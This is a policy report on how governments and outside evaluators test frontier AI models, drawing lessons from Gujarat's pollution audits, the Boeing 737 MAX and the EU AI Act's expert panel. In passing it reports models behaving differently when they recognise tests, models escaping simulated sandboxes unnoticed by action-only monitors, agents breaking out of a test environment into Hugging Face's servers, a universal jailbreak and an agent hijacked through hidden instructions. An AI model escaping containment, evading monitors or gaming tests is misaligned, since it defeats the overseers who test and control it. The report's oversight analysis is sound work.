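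Testers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by finding the internal activity that goes with that recognition, suppressing it and rerunning the test to compare the results. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes experiments of this kind. They require access to the model's internals (white-box access), so a laboratory that can only send inputs and read outputs has to rely on the developer's account of the results.

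Testers with less access rely heavily on what the model writes while it reasons, and this text is becoming less informative. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models in the study. The institute also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about one run in six ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

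### The American centre and classified testing

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require any public account of the tests or cover every frontier developer.

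Late in 2024 the American and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the centre began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its reports.

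The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The director it hired in April 2026 held the post for only days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as well. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

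The United States now does some of its AI testing in secret. A presidential order in June 2026 gave the lead on classified tests of models' hacking ability to the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. Developers can choose to give the government 30 days to examine a model before they release it to other trusted partners.

Keeping tests secret lets the government use attack methods it does not want to reveal, and prevents developers from accidentally training models on the test questions. But it also prevents independent scientists from checking whether the tests measure anything useful. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems holding details about models and their weaknesses could attract attackers. It also found that the order left the technical roles unclear and relied on existing funding. Tests of hacking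 ability do not cover biological weapons or how a model behaves towards ordinary users, so they could not replace the centre's wider work.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have a narrower role, which is to judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build a nuclear weapon. Their staff can do this because the laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons. A developer's own staff usually cannot, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president also told the energy secretary, along with defence and intelligence officials, to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing.

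### How many public testers a country needs

To work out who should test AI models, Stein and colleagues compared nine cases: aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. All were American except online platforms, for which they used the European Union's rules. For each, they asked who develops the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

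They used these cases to derive three steps for choosing an auditor. The government first judges how critical the check is, based on how severe and uncertain the harm is and how sensitive and costly the checking is. A critical check needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints. The government then considers how many checks there will be and who already has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skill and access to do them. Finally, it picks the kind of auditor whose strengths match those needs. A company may choose its own auditor only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardised.

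The difficulty is deciding how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues averaged each industry's ratings, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), on factors such as market concentration. Company accounts scored 1.43, aircraft 2.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, below the cybersecurity of defence contractors, to 2.86, above all nine cases. The method gives a government a sensible list of things to consider, but two governments could follow it and reach different answers.

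The staffing estimate has the same weakness. The researchers counted the public employees who work on audits in each American industry, then scaled the numbers to the US AI industry's estimated 2024 sales of $25 billion.

| Type of audit | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
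| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, company accounts | 30 or fewer each | Under 30 each |

The estimates range from under 30 to 2,000 staff, so the advice to plan for "100s" depends on judging that AI resembles the industries in the upper rows of the table. The nuclear figure is especially uncertain because it comes from multiplying a staff of 40 by at least 30. Stein and colleagues call all of these rough first estimates and acknowledge that an industry's size does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

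Another estimate is that investigating a single threat in depth, such as a model's help with biological weapons, might take up to a dozen auditors. A team covering six threats for two models at once could then need 144 people. Governments could reduce that number by reusing tests or by keeping a pool of approved outside experts for busy periods.

The British institute, with 100 or more technical staff, is near the bottom of the suggested range, and some of those people do research instead of testing new models. The American centre is almost certainly far below it. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, $10 million pays for 50 people and leaves nothing for computing. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department have many more experts, but there is no public count of those who test AI models.

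### What official testing has changed

In July 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer and log in to websites for its user. The centre found two software flaws that OpenAI's engineers initially thought were useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through hidden instructions. The attack, which worked about half the time, let an outsider control the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

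While working with Anthropic, the British institute's testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the safeguards missed them. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. This is more useful than blocking a single example, because attackers can often get around a narrow patch by changing a few details.

The Energy Department's weapons agency and national laboratories helped Anthropic build a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, contributing knowledge that Anthropic did not have. The classifier was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests in 2025, and Anthropic began using it on conversations with Claude.

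Testing can also change what a developer says about its own model. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that the model's behaviour would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. One of these incidents occurred in the British institute's testing, but Anthropic had disclosed others from its own tests, so the institute's work was only part of the reason for the change.

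These accounts come mainly from developers and governments, which have good reason to publicise successes. Nobody publishes a list of the weaknesses that official testers reported and developers did not fix. In the known cases, the company could also fix the problem without giving up much. None of them shows a laboratory persuading a developer to cancel or substantially delay an important release.

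### The case for and against a laboratory without powers

The main argument for keeping a testing laboratory separate from a regulator is that developers will show the laboratory more. A company that expects a fine for every weakness has a reason to give testers only what the law requires, and to have a lawyer present. Anthropic gave the British institute unfinished safeguards and internal security information without being ordered to. This is some evidence for the argument, although nobody knows what the company would have given a regulator.

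A developer that gives a laboratory access voluntarily can also withdraw it. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had skipped the British testers, according to Jones. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Ticong points out that this explanation is incomplete, because the US government had also restricted Mythos 5 and the British institute still tested it. The institute had published its report on Mythos 5's behaviour about a month before the new release. There is no evidence that the report was the reason Anthropic skipped the institute, but a laboratory that depends on developers' goodwill has to consider that possibility.

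The government replied only that the institute continued to collaborate with Anthropic. The institute did regain access, since the December study included a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, but it had missed the earlier period before launch, when its findings are most useful.

A laboratory's dependence on developers can affect what it publishes as well as what it tests. The newest model in the December study appears under the code name DERWENT, and the institute did not disclose who developed it. The institute may have had to agree to confidentiality to test the model early. The model escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of the runs in which it tried, but the public does not know which developer to ask about it.

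Voluntary sharing is least reliable when the information would hurt the company. Stein and colleagues cite oil companies' research on climate change and the auditors who withheld information in the Enron fraud. They recommend that regulators guarantee access for public bodies and researchers.

A testing laboratory may not need to be separate from a regulator to attract skilled staff. The British institute, which is not a regulator, has hired people from leading developers, but the FDA employs many scientists and has strong legal powers. Money and interesting work probably matter more than which organisation the testers belong to. The American centre has no regulatory powers, yet it has been short of both funds and stable leadership. Testers also build skill through continued access. In aviation and medicine, according to Stein and colleagues, public bodies learned enough from years of direct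 involvement to write clearer guidelines and let private auditors take over some of the work.

The separate laboratory's greatest weakness is that its findings may not lead to action. The December study reported that overseeing frontier models was getting harder, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) set out what this meant for oversight, but no British regulator has to respond to these findings. In the United States, government testers had examined Fable 5 before launch, but a report from Amazon led the Commerce Department to act. A laboratory inside a regulator could turn a bad result into an order the same week, though it would face more pressure to produce results that suited the regulator's policy.

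A legislature could give the laboratory a right to test models before release but no power to punish anyone. A separate agency would enforce that right and would have to respond in writing to the laboratory's serious findings by a fixed date, even if it decided to do nothing. Developers might then be less candid than they are with testers they have invited in, but they could no longer withhold a model because the laboratory's last report embarrassed them.

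## Outside evaluators and who chooses, pays and accredits them

Governments with too few testers can leave some of the work to outside evaluators, companies or non-profit organisations separate from the developer. The developer is the obvious source of income for these evaluators. Factories and public companies have long paid the auditors who check them, and in one case economists measured the effect of having someone else pay.

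### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules already required audit teams to have relevant degrees and to renew their certification with the regulator every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) on average for an audit.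 A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, some auditors had probably skipped measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had moved into consulting because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Experts from other institutions repeated a random fifth of the auditors' visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate auditors more.

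The difference is clear in the readings for particles in chimney smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of results between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Independent readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and repeat visits | 39% | 14% |

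Auditors still under-reported pollution, but the gap between their readings and the independent ones shrank from 54 percentage points to about 25. The pattern was similar for the other pollutants.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. A standard measure of organic pollution in wastewater averaged about 300 milligrams per litre under the old system and 150 under the new one. Particles in smoke fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, which still left the average plant above the legal limit of 150.

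Duflo and colleagues think plants cleaned up because accurate reports made penalties more likely. Extra checking alone seems to achieve less. In another part of the experiment, the researchers arranged for government inspectors to visit some plants about three times a year instead of 1.4. The regulator cited those plants for more violations but did not impose significantly more of its costly penalties. In a preliminary analysis, the estimated fall in pollution was half that from the audit reform and could have been due to chance.

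The new system cost about $580 more per plant each year, including $180 for the repeat visits. Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at over $7,000 per plant, but the estimates were too uncertain to prove that society gained overall. They also introduced random assignment, the higher fee, the repeat visits and the bonuses together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

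### What carries over to AI

Certification did not keep auditors honest, which is the most useful lesson for AI. Under the old system, plants chose from certified firms that had to meet standards of education and experience, and those firms still reported most readings as below the limit. A government that accredits AI evaluators and then lets developers choose among them would create a very similar system.

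Who chooses the evaluator affects how large a penalty is needed to keep it honest. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a damaging report would cut its chance of a new contract by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the evaluator $1 million on average. If an agency repeats one evaluation in five and always catches a false report, the penalty for a false report must exceed $5 million to deter cheating, because a one-in-five chance of losing $5 million is an average loss of $1 million. But if a public body assigns the next contract at random, a damaging report costs the evaluator nothing, and a small penalty or bonus may be enough. Duflo and colleagues also note that random assignment makes it cheaper to reward honesty.

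The repeat visits would be harder to copy in AI testing. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so two honest teams would get roughly the same number. With an AI model, their results may be very different because one team is better at drawing out its abilities. An agency could rerun the evaluator's recorded tests to check whether the report was honest, and hire a second team to attack the model afresh to check whether the first team was skilled enough.

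Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use. For AI, the NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), a US Commerce Department report, relayed warnings that too few people could evaluate AI systems. Few of those people can test for both biological weapons and hacking risks, so a public body would have to match evaluators to the job and choose at random only where several were suitable.

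AI evaluators may also be less tempted to cheat than Gujarat's small private auditors. The state's largest plants, which were not in the experiment, had to use bigger auditors such as engineering colleges. Duflo and colleagues suspected that these mostly non-profit institutions cared more about their reputations, but had no data on their accuracy. METR, a non-profit with a public reputation, is more like these institutions than the small private auditors. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access, so a central fund would solve only part of the problem unless the law also gave evaluators a right to test.

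### The Boeing 737 MAX

Delegation failed in aviation partly because the regulator did not learn about an important change. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work because it has too few engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed its employees who did this work. They acted on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them. About 1,500 employees did the work, and the FAA office that oversaw them had around 45 staff.

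The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to lower speeds and let it move part of the tail about four times as far, and a single faulty sensor could activate it. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

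Boeing also held back a test result. According to investigators for the US House of Representatives, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Faulty sensor readings later set off MCAS on two airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

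Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had felt torn between the two. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure". An outside evaluator is more independent than a manufacturer's own employee, so the case shows delegation at its weakest. But the missing information would have been a problem even for a completely honest outsider, who can only assess the design the company describes.

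Congress changed the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. The FAA also approves the individual employees whom a manufacturer picks for delegated work, and can fine a company that interferes with them. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would otherwise have needed far more engineers. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing's reorganised system was better but still left room for managers to retaliate.

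An AI developer could give an evaluator one version of a system, then add tools or loosen a safeguard before release. The evaluator's report would then describe a different version from the one released. Evaluators therefore need a contract, or preferably a law, that requires the developer to report such changes and pay for new tests when the changes matter.

### Choosing the evaluator

In the United States, developers mostly choose and pay evaluators themselves, and a recent agreement with the White House continues this. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control:

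- controls on its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

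The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so some auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against. If they help to write it, they will later be checking their own work. An audit of whether controls work as intended also doesn't establish whether they are adequate. For example, a filter could block everything on a developer's list of dangerous requests when the list itself is too short.

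Accreditation can at least exclude evaluators who lack the skill or have an obvious conflict of interest. The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, and its code of practice already give outside evaluators a role in assessing the most capable models. The code excuses a developer from using one if it searched early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. In July 2026 the Commission's AI Office asked experts from 19 organisations about a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, and published a report on the discussion in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that evaluators should know the relevant subject, be skilled at testing, and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The experts asked the AI Office to clarify several points, including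 how to score financial independence, and it may still change its position.

Financial independence is hard to score because nearly every evaluator receives something from developers. A sensible test would measure the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer, including consulting work, rather than just whether it accepts fees. The AI Office also has to avoid requirements so strict that few evaluators qualify, since developers could then use the code's exception and go without an outside evaluator.

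Singapore already accredits companies that test generative AI applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* advertises the scheme partly as a way to gain credibility and meet potential customers. Accreditation should attract more firms to the work, but it doesn't change who hires them. More competition could even make their evaluations less reliable. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical research on credit ratings which found that competition lowers the quality of information when clients can shop around for a good rating.

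The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to accredit evaluators and to stop developers from choosing their own. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that sets minimum standards for AI auditors, oversees the auditing firms and assigns them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to fund the system, and part of the fee would help new auditing firms enter the market. The proposal compares this with the auditing of public companies' accounts, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

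The optional fee is the weak point, because a developer that expects a bad audit has the most reason to stay out. The clearinghouse would then audit the companies that need it least. Customers or insurers might press developers to join, but a legal requirement would be more reliable. Duflo and colleagues concluded that Gujarat's regulator would have to treat failure to pay the audit fee as an offence.

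The clearinghouse might also face political influence. The Federation's proposal favours private auditors partly on the grounds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure when it accredits auditors and assigns them to companies.

### The contract, the tests and the report

The contract determines much of what an evaluator can find. It should specify which versions of the model the evaluator will receive, how much access it will have, how long it will have and which staff it may question. It should also require the developer to pay the full fee whatever the result, and prevent the developer from ending the work early because the first findings look bad.

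The contract or the law also has to settle who is liable for a wrong report. Financial auditors can be liable for giving false assurance. The NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* records one suggestion that, if AI auditors faced the same liability, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would protect the auditors, but an agency learns little from a bare "yes" unless it knows how often the test misses dangerous models. It would be better to hold evaluators liable for carelessness or dishonesty in running and reporting the tests. An evaluator that worked carefully and stated the limits of its method should not be liable because an attacker later found something new.

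During testing, the evaluator should record every attempt and any change of method so that others can rerun the work. It also needs to be able to follow up a surprising result that falls outside the original plan. A developer may reasonably object to an unlimited search of its systems, so the contract needs a quick way to settle such disputes, preferably through someone neither side employs.

Some of the hardest disagreements are over the right to publish. A developer has good reason to remove instructions for a working attack or details of how it trains its models from a report. It may also want to remove an embarrassing conclusion by calling it confidential. The evaluator could mark each deletion and state whether the missing material affects the conclusions, an option that the AI Office has put to experts. It could also publish its contract terms and list the access that the developer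 refused. Readers would then know, for example, that a favourable report came from a team that had no access to the model without its safeguards.

Evaluators make mistakes, so the developer should see a draft and be able to point out factual errors. The evaluator should decide whether to change the text, and the developer can publish a reply if it disagrees. If they disagree about a measurement, another team can repeat the test, provided the developer has kept the version of the model that the first team used.

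But a developer will complain only about errors that make its model look worse. If the evaluator overlooked a dangerous ability, the developer may not know, and has little reason to mention it if it does. A process that relies on complaints would therefore remove false alarms but leave missed dangers in place. The agency also needs to repeat some favourable evaluations, as the researchers did in Gujarat by choosing visits at random.

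### Evaluators inside the developer

Some evaluators want to work inside developers for months instead of testing a finished model for a week or two. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026 for a workshop in January 2027, calls this "embedded evaluation". An embedded evaluator works for a separate organisation but has much the same access to the developer's models, systems, staff and documents as an employee.

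Such an evaluator could examine models that the company uses only internally, read its incident records, and learn about a new training method before the company applies it. The evaluator would also be more likely to notice if the company changed a model after testing.

The arrangement resembles the US nuclear regulator's use of resident inspectors, who work full time at power plants, but they are public employees with legal backing. An embedded AI evaluator would depend on the developer for daily cooperation and might hope to work there later. The AI Office is asking whether evaluators should rotate between companies and wait before taking a job with a developer they have assessed. It is also asking how to judge an evaluator's experience when much of its past work is confidential and counting only published work could make the people who know developers best look the least qualified.

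Embedded evaluators also need the developer's staff to speak to them openly, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how difficult this can be. In July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give further details.

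The researchers disputed this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

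The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even in talking to an evaluator. It could also use a vague confidentiality rule to punish someone for being too frank. Mishandled secrets and unfair punishment would both be less likely if the developer and the evaluator agreed in writing which staff may speak to the evaluator without a manager present, what they may share and through which secure channel. The law could then protect anyone who kept to those terms, much as US aviation law now forbids manufacturers to interfere with employees doing delegated work.

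### Three ways to choose and pay

The proposals follow three main designs. In the first, the developer picks any evaluator it likes and pays it. In the second, the developer still pays the evaluator but must pick it from an accredited list. In the third, a public body assigns the evaluator and pays it from a levy on developers, as the Gujarat researchers did with their central pool. Proposed revisions to the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, would also have the government assign evaluators.

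| Design | Independence | Skill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks and pays | Weakest, because a harsh report can cost the evaluator its next contract | Can be excellent if the developer wants to find faults, but nobody sets a minimum | Lowest for the public, and quick to arrange |
| Developer picks from an accredited list | Better, because the list can exclude evaluators with serious conflicts, but the developer still controls repeat business | Has a minimum standard, though accreditation may lag behind new methods | Adds the cost of accreditation and may raise fees if few evaluators qualify |
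| Public body assigns and pays from a levy | Strongest towards the developer, but exposed to political pressure on the public body | Depends on how well the public body matches evaluators to tests | Highest, because it adds administration and repeat tests |

The first design has an advantage when a developer wants to know what is wrong with its model, because the developer can hire the best specialist in a particular attack within days and show that person things it would not show a stranger. An agency shouldn't discourage this kind of testing, but it shouldn't treat the results as independent evidence.

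A public body that assigns evaluators may be worse at recognising talent than a developer with expert staff. Evaluators also have less reason to improve if good work doesn't bring them more contracts. Paying evaluators more for accurate work, as in the second year of the Gujarat experiment, would help, although accuracy is harder to measure in AI evaluations. A developer should be able to object to an evaluator that is careless, has poor security or works for a competitor, but it shouldn't be able to keep objecting until it gets the one it wanted.

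The levy doesn't have to go through a government department. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a shared, independently managed fund. Assessors would qualify through a record of testing and strong internal security. It cites the example of the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially ran. Independent management also eases the worry that competitors might break antitrust law by pooling money. But if contributions are voluntary, a large developer can threaten to stop paying, which gives it some of the influence the fund was supposed to remove.

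A government could use all three designs for different tests. Developers could hire whomever they liked while improving a model, and use accredited evaluators for routine checks with well-understood methods. A public body should assign and pay the evaluator for any test on which a release decision depends. Stein and colleagues' comparison of other industries supports this split. There are few frontier models, so the extra cost would be small compared with what developers spend on training them. Finding enough skilled evaluators would be harder, and a public body would need to offer them steady work before the first urgent case arrives.

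## Expert advisory panels on AI

An agency that receives conflicting reports from several evaluators still needs someone to interpret them. Several groups of experts now advise governments on AI. The European Union's scientific panel is one of the few with a formal way to raise a concern about a particular model with an agency that can act on it.

### Sixty experts for the AI Office

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to set up a panel of independent experts to support enforcement of the Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, it must include at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. People from those countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats.

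The panel started late. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the 60 members until 1 June 2026, so the panel existed for only the last two months of that period.

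According to the European Commission, most members work at universities, and the rest come from research organisations, civil society and bodies linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. During their term, they may not work for or have a contract with an AI developer if this could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, also forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

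The panel is less independent of the agency it advises. The Commission selects the members and can dismiss those who break the rules. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, runs the panel's secretariat together with the Commission's in-house science service. The panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure.

But the AI Office needs the panel's help. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before its powers took effect, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for the news service Agence Europe. The panel has more members than the office had safety staff, although the members also have other jobs.

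### From a question to a recommendation

Work on an opinion usually begins with a question from the AI Office or a national authority. The Commission consults the chair and appoints one member as rapporteur to lead the work and two others as contributors. They can read published research and test reports. If at least three members want a public hearing with outsiders, the chair can ask the secretariat to arrange one.

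Sometimes the rapporteur needs documents that only the developer has. With the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to demand them. The rapporteur must show in the request that the work is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, and only for a limited time.

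Suppose the AI Office asks whether a new model could help criminals shut down a power grid. Suppose also that the test results resemble the British institute's for Mythos Preview, with some success against simulated office computers but no evidence about industrial equipment. The rapporteur would have to work out how a real grid differs from the simulation and whether the developer's safeguards would stop the same attack. The opinion could then recommend a second test on a defended network with industrial controls before the developer offers the model to everyone. A useful opinion would also state which result would change the experts' minds.

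The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for business secrets and anything that would harm the EU's strategic interests. Limiting access to confidential documents protects developers, but the other 57 members may then have to trust three colleagues about the most important evidence. The rapporteur could reduce this problem by telling the others which conclusions depend on confidential documents and how the opinion would differ without them.

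The panel's main known contribution so far has been questions for AI companies. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about models that had escaped human control and AI systems that improve themselves. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

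The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that members attended in person. They discussed the scope of their early work on evaluations, hacking, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Members could also propose topics of their own.

### The qualified alert

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a particular model. Members can start preparing one at any time, but a majority of the whole panel (31 of 60 members) must vote to send it.

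The European Commission's *Article 90*, which reproduces the Act's text, lists two grounds for an alert. The first is that the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The second is that it has reason to suspect that a model meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk has extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that meet those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

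The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It can include information the members gathered themselves. It doesn't have to prove the model is dangerous, which is sensible because the panel cannot compel a developer to provide the proof.

The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the information arrives. Before acting, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Office on the next steps.

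The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has four main powers it can use:

- **Requesting information.** It can demand documents and answers from the developer.
- **Evaluating the model.** Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can test the model through the interface that software developers use, or seek deeper access, including to source code. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests, including members of the panel.
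- **Requiring measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it tell a developer to comply with the Act, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. It can also order safeguards against a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concern.
- **Imposing a fine.** According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

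The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, ignores a required measure, refuses access to a model or gives misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. The developer can respond before the Commission decides, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer can also offer to reduce a systemic risk itself, and the Commission can then make that promise binding and close the case.

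A panel member who tests a model for the Commission is an adviser doing laboratory work. The Commission must check whether the testing would affect the member's impartiality in other panel work and, if so, give that work to someone else. Rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December 2026. The Commission's account of the November meeting mentions none. The 2025 regulation is unclear on whether the secretariat must publish alerts, so the panel could have sent one privately.

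The AI Office can use its powers without an alert. An alert guarantees that the office considers the panel's concern and decides within a fixed time, but it can decide to do nothing. The regulation does not require the office to explain why, although it must give reasons when it refuses a panel request for documents.

The majority rule may also delay warnings in specialised fields. Suppose 12 of the 60 members know a great deal about biological weapons and all of them want to send an alert. They still need 19 votes from members who know much less about the subject. A majority is a reasonable requirement for recommending that the Commission withdraw a model, because a mistake would affect many people. An alert only starts an inquiry, so a lower threshold might be better, such as the one-third that the panel already uses for requesting documents.

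### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing.

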